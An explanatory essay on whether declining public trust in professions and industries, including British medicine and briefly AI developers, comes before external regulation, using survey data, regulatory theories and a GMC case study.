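# Does declining public trust in developers and professions precede external regulation?

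## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Many professions and industries set their own standards and discipline their own members, often under powers granted by law. A familiar claim is that a group that loses the public's trust will soon lose this arrangement and face outside regulation. Senior doctors have made this claim about medicine. The same reasoning would apply to artificial intelligence companies, which write many of their own safety rules.

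Linda Patterson (1999) made one of the plainest statements of the claim in *Self-regulation*, written after two surgical scandals. Patterson, a member of the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers and disciplines British doctors, warned that if doctors failed to deal with poor practice, the public would lose further confidence in them. "Regulation will then assuredly be imposed from outside the profession," she wrote. Cruess and Cruess (2005), in *The Medical Profession and Self-Regulation*, describe an unwritten social contract in which society grants doctors autonomy, status and the privilege of regulating themselves in return for a promise of competence and integrity. They argued that society had already cut back medicine's powers after "major lapses in self-regulation and a consequent decrease in trust". A leading article in The Independent, a British newspaper, extended the point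 to the police and the press: "A system of self-regulation will only survive if it enjoys public confidence."

### Terms

Public trust means the share of people who say in a survey that they trust a group or have confidence in it, so each trust figure depends on the question asked.

A profession is an occupation with controlled entry, specialist training and a body that sets and enforces its standards. Byyny (2018) quotes a fuller definition, published by the Cruesses in 2004, in which a profession's commitments to competence, integrity and altruism form the basis of a social contract, and society grants self-regulation in return. That definition complicates a test, because if professions by definition hold their privileges in exchange for good conduct, the claim that they lose those privileges through misconduct is already partly true. Scholars also disagree about whether the bargain exists.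 Adams describes a school of sociologists, following Max Weber, who argue that professions pursue self-regulation to monopolise markets, rewards and status.

Self-regulation means standards that the profession or industry itself sets and enforces, whether or not a law backs them. External regulation means binding rules or discipline controlled by people outside the group, usually the state. The same institution can count as either, depending on who controls it. Doctors elected more than half of the members of the UK's General Medical Council in the 1990s, and Cruess and Cruess thought a lay majority would end self-regulation, even though the council would keep its name and duties.

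AI developers, the companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, are an industry rather than a profession because their staff need no licence to practise. They still regulate themselves when they write their own safety rules and check them with their own evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves.

### Trust in whom

People can trust their own doctor, distrust the leaders of medicine and have hardly any opinion of the regulator. *Trust in Medicine, the Health System & Public Health* (Blendon and Benson, 2022) collects American polls in which trust varies widely with the question. In 2021, 38% of adults told the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, that they had a great deal of confidence in "the people running" medicine. In another poll, 77% rated the honesty and ethics of doctors highly. Half of the public trusted medical advice from the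 Food and Drug Administration, the agency that approves drugs, "a lot" or "somewhat". Some of the difference must come from the wording, because "a great deal" is a stronger answer than "somewhat". Ranking countries on each question separately avoids this problem. In a survey of 29 countries, the United States tied for 24th on trust in the medical profession but came third on patients' satisfaction with their last visit to a doctor.

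In Britain, the public has more confidence than doctors do in the medical regulator, the GMC. The GMC found in 2025 that 83% of patients and the public had confidence in how it regulates doctors, against 44% of doctors. An earlier survey, the GMC's *Corporate strategy and stakeholder perceptions baseline survey*, came after the case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor whom the GMC had fought to strike off after a child's death. Three in four doctors had lost some confidence in the GMC over the previous year, while 84% of the public had confidence in how doctors were regulated. *GMC Corporate Strategy and Perceptions Tracking Survey 2024* (Gorsia, Britton-Drewry and colleagues, 2025) found that the public's opinion of the GMC depended largely on its opinion of doctors, so the public's confidence may reflect little separate judgement of the regulator.

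A claim about falling trust has to specify whose trust is falling, and in whom or what. Patterson's editorial reports a loss of confidence in the profession, but the critics she describes asked whether doctors could monitor one another. Someone who has confidence in the profession may still want outsiders to deal with bad doctors.

### The chain of steps

For distrust to bring about regulation, four things must happen, and any of them might not. A failure must come to light, and it must lower trust in the group. People who have lost trust must then want outside rules, and politicians must act because people want them.

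A failure may leave public trust unchanged. The GMC's *Promoting and maintaining public confidence in the medical profession* found that 87% of respondents agreed that most doctors can be trusted to do a good job. Respondents knew little about regulation and based their confidence mainly on their own experience of care, which a scandal in a distant hospital does not change.

Lost trust may also not lead people to demand rules, because they can distrust the government at least as much as the group it would regulate. In the early 2010s, for example, 56% of American adults opposed a government body that would recommend whether public programmes should pay for costly drugs and procedures. Blendon and Benson interpret this as distrust of both government and medical experts.

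The last link depends on politicians, who have their own opinions and answer to particular voters. Blendon and Benson cite substantial research finding that members of Congress often depart from overall public opinion in their votes and follow the views of their own party's supporters more closely. British legislators also differ from the public. In the GMC's *Parliamentarians' perceptions survey 2026* (2026), 63% of them had confidence in the GMC, about twenty points below the public figure from the year before. Politicians can also respond directly to the failure itself, in which case regulation follows both a scandal and a drop in trust, even though the drop did not contribute to it.

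### Four readings of the claim

"Loss of trust leads to regulation" can mean at least four things, and different evidence counts against each.

| Reading of the claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling trust comes first | When a group both loses trust and comes under external regulation, the loss of trust is the earlier event | Trust begins to fall only after the regulation |
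| Falling trust is a cause | Had trust held up, the regulation would have come later, in a weaker form or not at all | The same regulation would have come at the same time with trust intact |
| Falling trust is necessary | External regulation never comes without an earlier fall in trust | The state regulates a group whose trust was steady or rising |
| Falling trust is sufficient | Every large fall in trust brings external regulation within a stated time | A group loses trust and stays free of external regulation |

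The professionals mostly claim that public distrust is sufficient to bring about external regulation. Patterson's "assuredly" implies that a distrusted profession always loses its powers. According to The Independent, trust is necessary for self-regulation to survive, which means that losing trust is enough to end self-regulation. None of these writers claims that regulation can come only through distrust. Cruess and Cruess expected some external regulation of doctors' financial conflicts of interest because such conflicts often border on the illegal.

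The claim that falling trust is sufficient to bring external regulation can be tested only if it specifies how far trust must fall and how soon regulation must follow. Otherwise, if trust has fallen by five points and no law has followed, a defender can reply that the fall was too small or that the law is still to come. A testable version might be that a fall of ten points within five years brings external regulation within the next five. A negative case, in which trust fell that far but regulation did not follow in time, would refute this version.

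Most people who repeat the claim probably mean, more loosely, that a fall in trust makes regulation more likely. One counterexample does not refute that. Testing it requires comparing how often regulation follows a fall in trust with how often it comes to groups that kept the public's trust. A list of regulated professions cannot provide either rate, no matter how many of them had lost trust beforehand, because it leaves out the groups that were not regulated.

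The causal reading is the hardest to test because it concerns what would have happened if trust had not declined. Showing that trust fell before regulation arrived is not enough to establish causation, since a scandal may have caused both.

### An invented example

Suppose a country's lift inspectors train, license and discipline one another through their own council. Each spring a polling company asks the public whether they trust the inspectors to do their job properly. In 2007 parliament passes a law that moves discipline from the council to a state board. All the figures are invented.

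| Year | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust lift inspectors (%) | 71 | 70 | 71 | 62 | 55 | 52 | 51 | 50 |

Trust holds steady until 2003, then falls by 19 points over the next three years, and the law comes after that fall. At least three different sequences of events could have produced these numbers.

In one scenario, distrust causes the regulation. A lift falls in the autumn of 2003, and reporters discover that the council had ignored complaints about the inspector. The government is content to leave the matter to the council, but polls show trust continuing to fall, opposition candidates start to campaign on lift safety, and in 2006 ministers draft a bill to protect their seats. They would not have drafted it if trust had recovered in 2005.

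The accident could also have produced the law by itself. Within a week, ministers could have appointed an inquiry and promised to carry out whatever it recommended. The inquiry could then have taken two years to recommend a state board, and parliament another two to create one. Meanwhile, the public would have read about the accident and lost trust. In that case, the accident would be a common cause of the fall in trust and the law, and the law would have passed in 2007 even if trust had not fallen.

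Another possibility is that the law was already in preparation. In this scenario, the government had published a plan in 2002 to put all the building trades under state boards, and it reached the lift inspectors in 2007. Ministers mentioned the accident and the polls in their speeches, but neither caused the law.

These histories could be told apart by process tracing, which means checking within a single case whether each step that a causal claim requires left the evidence it should have left. If distrust drove the law, drafting began after trust fell, and ministers' papers should show them worrying about it. If the accident drove the law, the commitment to act came before the polls moved. If the law was already in preparation, there should be a plan from 2002 that includes much the same board. More years of polling would not settle the question. Neither would a Granger test, which checks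 whether past values of one series help to predict another beyond that other series' own past, because opinion reacts to an accident within months and a parliament takes years.

The histories can also combine. Distrust may speed up or toughen a law that was coming anyway, which makes it a cause of the law's date or severity but not of its existence. This complicates Patterson's warning, because she reported in the same editorial that the government had already taken more powers to amend the law on the GMC. The stated aim was to save parliamentary time, but she found the timing "interesting" and noted that the change would help ministers respond quickly to public outrage.

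### Measuring trust

Unlike the invented inspectors, real professions seldom have a yearly poll that repeats the same question, and before the 1960s they had almost no polls of this kind. The pollster Louis Harris first asked Americans in February 1966 how much confidence they had in the people running a list of institutions. According to Smith's *Can We Have Confidence in Confidence?*, he asked again in January 1967, but only of people who had voted or registered, and then not until August 1971. Blendon and Benson report that the share with a great deal of confidence in the leaders of medicine fell from 73% in 1966 to 57% in 1973. Because of the gap of four and a half years, this series can't show whether a law passed in 1969 came before, during or after the fall. For earlier periods, historians have to infer trust from newspapers, pamphlets and votes, which are better evidence of what active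 people thought than of what most people thought.

The questions also change. Smith found that Harris had used six variations on the original wording by 1977. In several surveys, the confidence question came shortly after a set of gloomy statements, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, which Smith thought might well lower the answers. *A Comparison of Two Confidence Scales* (Smith, 1993) compares two sets of confidence questions from the same 1991 survey. About 25% of respondents had a great deal of confidence in the people running "organized religion", while 39% chose one of the top two of five answers for "churches and religious organizations". For Congress, which both sets named in nearly the same words, the figures were 18% and 25%. Joining two such series end to end would produce a jump of seven to fourteen points that no event had caused.

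Small changes in survey results may not reflect real changes in trust, even when the question wording stays the same. In Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), 85% of British adults trusted doctors to tell the truth, down from 88% a year earlier. With about a thousand people in each survey, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly that size. Ipsos (2025) also cautions that the index, which dates from 1983, switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews in 2020, so comparisons across that year are less reliable.

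A larger difficulty is that trust in most American institutions has fallen together. Smith and Son (2013), in *Trends in Public Attitudes about Confidence in Institutions*, found that the share of people with a great deal of confidence, averaged across twelve institutions, fell from 29.9% in 1973–77 to 22.6% in 1993–96. Brady and Kent (2022), in *Fifty Years of Declining Confidence & Increasing Polarization in Trust in American Institutions*, found that confidence in fourteen of sixteen nonpolitical institutions was lower in 2010–21 than in the 1970s. The decline has not reversed. In June 2026, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, an average of 27% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in fourteen institutions, twelve of which were at or near their lowest points. The medical system was very close to that average, at 28%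 in Gallup's topline figures (2026).

Much of what these confidence questions measure may have little to do with the group they name. In the 1991 data, every confidence item was positively correlated with every other. Smith took this as a sign that the answers largely reflect a general trust in society and its leaders. Brady and Kent speculate that events specific to an institution account for about a third of the overall decline, and that broad social changes and party politics account for about a third each.

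A partial remedy is to compare each group with the others. If trust in all other occupations had fallen by 12 points and trust in the lift inspectors by 21, only nine points of the decline would be specific to the inspectors. General distrust might also lead to regulation, but it would probably bring new rules for many industries at about the same time, not just for the one with the accident.

### Dating regulation

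A regulation has several dates, and which one is used can reverse the order of events. In the history where the government published its plan in 2002, suppose the state board heard its first case in 2009. Trust fell before the regulation was passed in 2007 and enforced in 2009, but the fall began more than a year after the proposal, so regulation came first if it is dated from the proposal.

The date a regulation was proposed is the best guide to whether distrust could have started the process, since a cause cannot come after its effect. The date it passed shows when politicians committed themselves, and distrust may have affected that decision even if it played no part in the proposal. The date enforcement began matters most for studying how regulation affects trust afterwards. Regulation may also lower trust before it is enforced, because public debate over a bill gives a profession's critics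 months of publicity.

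## Why distrust might lead to regulation, and the rival explanations

People who distrust an industry often distrust the government too, so it is not obvious why they would want the government to regulate it. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) offers an explanation. In its mathematical model, distrust leads people to vote for regulation even when they know that officials take bribes, and regulation in turn makes people less trustworthy. Other theories attribute the same regulation to a scandal, lobbying by the industry itself, the doubts of officials and experts, or a government's wider plans.

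### The model

In the model, families choose whether to raise their children to be civic or uncivic. Those children can then do routine work, which adds nothing to output, or start a business. A business produces an amount equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the owner is uncivic, it also harms other people, for example by polluting or selling dangerous goods. Aghion and colleagues call this harm *e* and assume it is greater than 1, so it always exceeds what the business produces. Civic owners do no harm and produce very slightly more, by an amount ε.

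People then vote on whether to regulate entry into business, and the model assumes that they choose whichever policy is better for society as a whole. Under regulation, an official must approve each new business. Officials come from the same population as everyone else, and they cannot tell which applicants are civic. A civic official turns everyone away because any applicant might be uncivic. An uncivic official demands a bribe, which civic applicants refuse to pay. The most profitable bribe is 1/2, because a higher one would drive away too many applicants and a lower one would bring in too little from each. Businesses therefore open only when an uncivic owner who expects to produce more than 1/2 faces an uncivic official.

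If α is the share of people who are civic, net output per person is:

- without regulation: 1/2 + αε − (1 − α)e
- with regulation: (1 − α)² × 1/2 × (3/4 − e)

Without regulation, every business opens and produces 1/2 on average, and each one with an uncivic owner does harm *e*. With regulation, the chance that the owner and the official are both uncivic is (1 − α)². Half of these owners can afford the bribe, and their businesses produce 3/4 on average, minus the harm *e*.

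Suppose that the harm is 2 and that ε is too small to matter.

| Civic share of the population | 0% | 50% | 70% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net output without regulation | −1.50 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Net output with regulation | −0.63 | −0.16 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Voters choose | regulation | regulation | regulation | free entry | free entry |

In Aghion and colleagues' model, voters switch from regulation to free entry when about 73% of people are civic. Where nobody is civic, every official takes bribes, but the cost of the bribe still keeps half of the would-be owners out of business, all of whom would have done more harm than good. Society loses 0.63 per person with corrupt regulation and 1.50 without it, a result they summarize as "Government is bad, but business is worse." People would like even more control, since a complete ban on business would reduce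 the loss to zero.

Both extremes are stable against small disturbances. Under free entry, a civic person earns slightly more than an uncivic one, so families raise civic children and the civic share grows. Under regulation, a civic person cannot open a business, while an uncivic one can buy a permit and collect bribes when serving as an official. When half the population is civic, being uncivic is worth an extra 0.19, so families raise uncivic children and the civic share shrinks. If the civic share slipped from 100% to 90%, voters would keep free entry and the next generation would go back to being civic.

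Because of the threshold, a large fall in trust need not bring regulation. In the example, a fall in the civic share from 100% to 75% changes nothing, while a further fall to 70% brings regulation. The outcome depends on the level trust reaches, so a test that measures only the size of the fall could miss the effect. Distrust also creates a demand for rules only when people fear serious harm. With a harm of 0.2, which is below the range that Aghion and colleagues allow, the same formulas would favour free entry even if nobody were civic (0.30 against 0.275).

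The model fits whole countries better than single professions. It concerns trust in people generally, and it assumes that this trust is accurate, so people distrust businesses because businesses are dishonest. But a scandal can destroy trust in a profession by revealing misconduct that had gone on for years. Aghion and colleagues tested the model on surveys from many countries and describe the evidence that distrust leads to regulation as "consistent with, if not proving" causation.

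### Crises

According to crisis theory, disasters and scandals lead to regulation, and any fall in trust is a side effect. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018) lists laws that fit this pattern. For example, the British Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 followed widespread bankruptcies, and the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 followed the stock market crash of 1929.

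In a 1972 essay that Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length, the economist Anthony Downs explained why such laws have to come quickly. At first, a problem worries only some experts and interest groups. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the government can solve the problem soon. As people discover what a solution would cost, and how many of them benefit from the way things are, they become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. But any agencies the government has set up by then almost always survive.

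*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this idea on 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. Activity in a policy area peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In the areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66% higher afterwards, which supports Downs's point that institutions outlast public attention. However, people can be very concerned about a problem such as poor transport without distrusting those who run the buses and railways.

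Crisis theory and the distrust model differ most clearly on groups that lose trust gradually, without any scandal. Such a group should still face regulation eventually if distrust is the cause, but not if a crisis is required. Crisis theory also implies that a sufficiently shocking event will bring regulation to a group that the public still trusts.

In 1955, the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that public anger creates regulatory commissions. Once the public loses interest, he argued, the commissions deal mainly with the industry and come to protect it, a pattern called regulatory capture.

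### Industries that want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation usually serves the industry from the start, because the industry asked for it. The state can keep out competitors, which a firm can rarely do by itself. Industries often prefer this to a cash subsidy, because new firms would enter to claim a share of the cash. Voters tolerate such regulation because each loses too little to justify the effort of learning about it. By Stigler's account, oil import quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, but a politician who opposed every such favour would make enemies of many rich industries and gain few votes.

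Licensed occupations are one of Stigler's main examples, because making it a crime to work without a licence keeps competitors out. Stigler expected large occupations concentrated in cities to win licensing laws early, since they had more votes and could organise more easily. For each of 11 occupations, including doctors, lawyers and barbers, Stigler compared the years in which American states first introduced licensing. The results were weak, with only nine of the 22 estimated effects statistically significant, although all nine were in the expected direction. Veterinarians provided better support. Their main customers, livestock farmers, had a strong interest in opposing higher fees, and licensing came later in states with more livestock relative to the rural population.

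An industry can also use regulation against a rival. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. These rules protected the railways from competition and were not a response to public distrust of truckers.

In Stigler's theory, trust does not need to fall before regulation arrives. A well-regarded occupation might even find it easier to persuade legislators that only qualified people should practise. But a licensing board run by an occupation's own members is self-regulation backed by law, so the theory explains how professions gained their powers better than how they lost them. It also does not easily explain rules on health, safety and the environment, which spread in the 1970s and were opposed by many industries.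 The economist Sam Peltzman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), thought that capture fitted trucking and occupational licensing but not this newer kind of regulation. Moss and Carpenter likewise conclude from more recent research that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional".

### Elites who lose faith first

Polls of the public may miss the distrust that leads to regulation. Officials, judges and researchers see complaints and failure rates that never reach the newspapers, and they may conclude years before the public does that a profession cannot police itself. Since they also advise on laws and draft them, they can act on that view while the public still trusts the profession. A later scandal may just give them an opportunity to propose a plan they already had. If this is right, critical reports and internal papers should come first,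 then a proposal, and then a fall in public trust, if trust falls at all.

Political scientists have often defined focusing events in a way that rules this out. Thomas Birkland's influential definition, for example, requires that policymakers and the public learn of the event at the same time. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) drops that condition, pointing out that Goldman Sachs knew the market was collapsing in the 2008 financial crisis well before the public did.

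The main objection is that officials who know about a problem may still be too weak to overcome an industry's lobbying. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, the political scientist Grossmann (2026) asked Taeku Lee, who studies public opinion, whether convincing elites might be enough. Lee cited the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's argument that the result of a conflict depends on how far its audience joins in. The objection is weaker where the industry has few allies, or where the government can change the rules without a new law.

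### Governments with wider plans

A government may regulate a profession as part of a larger programme, such as reorganising the health service or opening closed trades to competition. It will then regulate many groups in turn, including some that the public trusts. Hail and colleagues describe a related view, that ideology drives regulation and politicians hostile to markets use scandals to pass punitive laws.

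Peters and Hogwood's figures partly support this account. Reorganisation peaked in the 1930s for public works, agriculture and commerce, during Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and in the 1960s for welfare and transport, during Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programmes. No policy area peaked in the 1950s. But the New Deal was a response to an economic crisis, so the figures also fit crisis theory.

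A reform programme and a general decline in trust should both bring similar rules for several groups at about the same time. If the rules were planned before trust declined, that would be evidence that the programme explains them.

### Quiet issues and hard issues

Lee and Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, think distrust and scandal may also work together. Their view builds on Culpepper's earlier research into how business gets its way, which *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010) sums up as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

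Most business regulation is a quiet issue, meaning that few voters follow it. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, explains that politicians tend to leave such issues to committees of experts, many of whom work for firms or were appointed by them. Journalists also turn to businesspeople for explanations and quotes. Other organised groups can benefit in the same way, as powerful trade unions do in Denmark.

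A scandal can draw public attention to an issue that had received little. Culpepper and Lee argue that many people already resent large companies but have no effective way to express it. A scandal gives them all the same information at once and turns their resentment into visible anger, which makes it politically risky to side with the industry. For regulation to follow, someone must also have a proposal ready and persist until it passes. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler distinguish between making voters want stricter rules and making them care more about the issue. If voters want stricter rules but hardly care about the issue, politicians may avoid a fight with the industry.

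Scandals should change opinion most on what political scientists call hard issues, which require people to work through unfamiliar details. On easy issues, people know at once what they think, often because their party has taken a side. Culpepper, Jung and Lee (2024), in *Banklash*, treat financial regulation as a hard issue. In each of the six countries they surveyed, at least 40% of people said they understood the important issues in finance and banking only slightly well or not well at all. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash*, stresses that these voters knew how little they understood, which left them open to persuasion. Americans are unusually confident that they understand climate change, and Culpepper and Lee think this helps explain why a scandal about an oil company had so little effect on American climate policy.

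People who admit they know little about an industry can still split along party lines after a scandal. More than 70% of the people Culpepper and Lee surveyed about cryptocurrency said they did not know much about it, yet Democrats and Republicans drew different lessons from the collapse of the exchange FTX. Prospect's reviewer suspects that such splits are becoming normal, because the book's best examples are at least ten years old and the news media have since become more divided. Lee told Grossmann that the average effect across all scandals might be small. The theory therefore explains how a scandal can lead to regulation without giving a reason to expect that one usually will.

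Existing distrust still matters in this theory, because it determines how much anger a scandal can provoke. Culpepper suggests that Europeans reacted more strongly than Americans to the oil company scandal partly because they already resented fossil fuel companies more. If so, two groups could have equally bad scandals and only the less trusted one would face new rules.

### When regulation changes trust

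Causation can also run from regulation to trust. Patients cannot easily judge a surgeon's skill, but they may trust a stranger to operate on them if they believe the state removes dangerous surgeons. In a model by the economist Paolo Pinotti, which Aghion and colleagues cite, regulation screens out bad producers. Trust should then rise once enforcement begins. A profession might ask for outside regulation to regain the public's trust.

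Regulation can also weaken trust by replacing goodwill with compliance. If the law requires doctors to report their mistakes, a patient can no longer tell whether a doctor who does so is honest or just following the law. Aghion, Algan and Cahuc, who also co-wrote *Regulation and Distrust*, similarly think that minimum wages make it harder for firms and workers to learn whether the other side is willing to cooperate. Hail and colleagues point out that explicit rules may also bring more scandals to light, because they allow a regulator to identify conduct as unlawful.

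Removing controls does not necessarily restore trust. Aghion and colleagues consider a country where the state has banned private business and few people are civic. When the state allows business under regulation, officials can sell permits, and people benefit from being uncivic. Suppose half the population is civic at first and 80% of each generation copies its parents. The other 20% choose for themselves and become uncivic, so the civic share falls to 40% in the next generation and 32% in the one after.

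### What each theory predicts

A scandal followed by a law would fit most of these theories, so they have to be compared on other points as well. Few of the theorists made predictions about polls of trust in a single profession, so many of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Explanation | Order of events | Size of the effect | Expected exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust creates demand for rules | Trust falls, more people want regulation, and a law follows | Little change until trust crosses a threshold, then strict regulation | Distrusted groups that can do little harm |
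| Crisis | An event comes first; the law may come before or after any fall in trust | Depends on how shocking the event is, not on how far trust falls | Slow declines in trust without an event; cases where the public loses interest before a law passes |
| Industry wants regulation | Lobbying comes first, while trust may be steady or high | Strict limits on new competitors, weaker rules on conduct | Small or scattered occupations; those with well-organised customers |
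| Elites lose faith first | Private criticism and a proposal come before any fall in public trust | Depends on the faults that insiders have found | Groups with enough political allies to block reform |
| Wider government programme | A plan or election comes first, then rules for several groups | Similar across groups, whatever the trust in each | Groups outside the programme or with influence over the government |
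| Scandal makes a quiet issue noisy | Resentment builds up, a scandal breaks, attention rises, and a law follows | Largest where resentment is strong and voters know they understand little | Issues on which voters or the news media are already divided by party |
| Regulation changes trust | Regulation comes first, then trust rises or falls | Larger when people notice the rules or their enforcement | Rules that the public never hears about |

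## How British doctors lost self-regulation while the public still trusted them

In 1999, most members of the General Medical Council were doctors elected by other doctors. Ten years later the council had no elected members, lay people held half of its seats, and a separate body could challenge its disciplinary decisions in court. At least 87% of the public trusted doctors to tell the truth in every yearly poll over that decade. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that professions lose their powers because they lose the public's trust. But scandals came before most of the reforms, and they may have turned people against the council rather than doctors.

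### How process tracing works

In process tracing, which could distinguish between the lift inspectors' three histories, some kinds of evidence count more than others. Some evidence must exist if an explanation is true, so its absence counts strongly against the explanation, although its presence proves little. For example, a suspect who was in another city cannot have committed a burglary, but being in the right city does not prove guilt. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because an explanation that doesn't fit through the hoop is rejected. Other evidence, known as a smoking gun, would be very hard to account for unless the explanation were true. An example would be a private note in which a minister asks for a bill because trust in doctors is falling in the polls. Failing to find such a note would mean much less, since ministers do not write everything down.

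The weight of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the others. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that distrust drove a reform, and thinks polls would show steady trust 5% of the time if distrust was the cause and 60% of the time if it was not. Finding steady trust changes the odds from 1:1 to 1:12, lowering the probability that distrust drove the reform from 50% to about 8%. These figures are invented, and real cases seldom allow exact ones.

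If distrust explains the British reforms, public trust in doctors must have fallen before ministers committed to them. Polls showing no earlier fall would rule out this explanation, though an earlier fall would not prove it (a "hoop test"). Early criticism from insiders, or similar rules for other health professions, would support the rival theories.

### The system before the scandals

The Medical Act 1858 set up a register of qualified doctors and the body that became the GMC. From the beginning, the council could strike a doctor off for serious professional misconduct. Mannion, Davies and colleagues (2019) report in *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors* that these cases usually involved sexual misconduct, and that the council was reluctant to pursue incompetence until the 1980s. Codes of conduct treated questioning a colleague's skill as misconduct.

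Donald Irvine, a family doctor who was then president of the General Medical Council (GMC), described the system's weaknesses to the public inquiry into the Bristol heart surgery scandal. The Bristol Inquiry's *Professional regulation* summarises his evidence. Between 1984 and 1995 the council acted only when someone complained, and it had to find serious misconduct beyond reasonable doubt, the standard that criminal courts use. It did not search newspapers for reports of bad doctors, though Irvine agreed that the law would not have stopped it from asking a journalist whether they wished to complain. Even when a doctor's work was plainly unsatisfactory, a charge of misconduct was hard to establish, which "left the public exposed".

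The GMC had recognised this problem before the Bristol case was heard. It had been adding lay members since at least 1984, and it sought a law that would let it examine a doctor's work over time instead of a single incident. Parliament passed that law in 1995, and the new procedures began in July 1997. Trust in doctors rose slightly between 1993 and 1997, so this early reform fits the theory that insiders lose faith before the public does better than it fits an explanation based on public distrust.

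### Three scandals

At Bristol Royal Infirmary, two surgeons kept operating on children's hearts despite a high death rate and repeated warnings from an anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin. Mannion and colleagues attribute up to 35 deaths to this. In June 1998 the GMC found both surgeons guilty of serious professional misconduct, along with the hospital trust's chief executive, who was also a doctor. The government announced a public inquiry the same month.

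Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, killed about 250 patients between 1972 and 1998. In 1976, after a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to obtain drugs for himself, the GMC sent him a warning letter and let him continue to practise. In January 2000, a jury convicted him of 15 murders, and another public inquiry followed.

A pathologist at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, had kept organs from dead children without their parents' knowledge. The scandal came to light in 1999 through a witness's evidence to the Bristol inquiry. The official report on Alder Hey came out in January 2001.

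### How the profession lost control

In July 2000 the government proposed a council to oversee the GMC and the regulators of the other health professions. The Bristol inquiry recommended something similar a year later, and Parliament created the council in 2002. The council could refer disciplinary decisions to the High Court if it thought them too lenient. The GMC shrank from 104 members to 35 in 2003. Lay people held 40% of the seats on the smaller GMC, and elected doctors kept a narrow majority.

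The larger change came after the Shipman Inquiry, in its fifth report in December 2004, accused the GMC of putting doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety. The inquiry also criticised the council's plan for revalidation, a periodic check on each doctor's fitness to practise. The government postponed the plan and asked Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, to review the whole system. He reported in July 2006. In February 2007 a white paper, *Trust, Assurance and Safety*, proposed ending the elected majority and lowering the standard of proof at disciplinary hearings to the civil one, under which a panel decides whether an allegation is more likely than not to be true.

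The civil standard of proof took effect in 2008. From January 2009 the council had 12 doctors and 12 lay members, all appointed by an independent commission. Revalidation finally began in December 2012. It requires doctors to show every five years, mainly through yearly appraisals, that they are fit to practise.

Doctors still take part in regulation after these changes, holding half of the seats on the council and carrying out the appraisals. Chamberlain (2017), in *Malpractice, Criminality, and Medical Regulation*, found that after the standard of proof was lowered, the GMC gave more advice and warnings and agreed more retraining, but no more doctors lost their licences. However, doctors no longer choose who governs them, and outsiders can challenge the governors' decisions, so this is external regulation in the sense used here. Some critics thought self-regulation had ended much earlier.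 An opinion piece in spiked, *Policing the medical profession* (November 2001), argued that the growing number of lay members had already effectively ended it.

### What the polls found

MORI, a polling company that later became part of Ipsos, first asked the British public about doctors in 1983. Interviewers read out a list of types of people and asked whether respondents "generally trust them to tell the truth, or not". Ipsos' *Most Trusted Profession* gives the results to 2007. Later figures come from Ipsos' *Doctors Remain Most Trusted Profession* (2009), the Northern Irish news site 4NI's *Doctors top poll of trust in the professions*, and a short item in the British Medical Journal, *In brief* (2013). The most recent figures come from Ipsos MORI's *Veracity Index 2019* and *Veracity Index 2021*, and from Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2020* and 2025 edition.

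| Year | Trust doctors to tell the truth (%) | Scandals and reforms |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 82 | |
| 1993 | 84 | |
| 1997 | 86 (April) | New GMC procedures for poor performance (July) |
| 1998 | no poll | GMC ruling on Bristol (June) |
| 1999 | 91 (January) | |
| 2000 | 87 (February) | Shipman's conviction (January); proposal for an oversight council (July) |
| 2001 | 89 (March) | Alder Hey report (January); Bristol inquiry report (July) |
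| 2002 | 91 (February) | Act creating the oversight council |
| 2003 | 91 | Smaller GMC, 40% lay |
| 2004 | 92 | Shipman Inquiry's report on the GMC (December) |
| 2005 | 91 | |
| 2006 | 92 | Donaldson's review (July) |
| 2007 | 90 | White paper (February) |
| 2008 | 92 | Civil standard of proof |
| 2009 | 92 | End of the elected majority (January) |
| 2011 | 88 | |
| 2012 | | Start of revalidation (December) |
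| 2013 | 89 (telephone) | |
| 2018 | 92 | |
| 2019 | 93 | |
| 2020 | 91 (telephone) | |
| 2021 | 91 (telephone) | |
| 2024 | 88 (telephone) | |
| 2025 | 85 (telephone) | |

Trust in doctors was five points higher seven months after the Bristol ruling than a year before the ruling. Trust could have fallen briefly and recovered between those two polls. But it was ten points higher in 2006, just before the white paper, than in 1983. A general rise in trust accounts for only part of that ten-point increase, since the other 12 groups in both the 1983 and 2006 polls gained five points on average.

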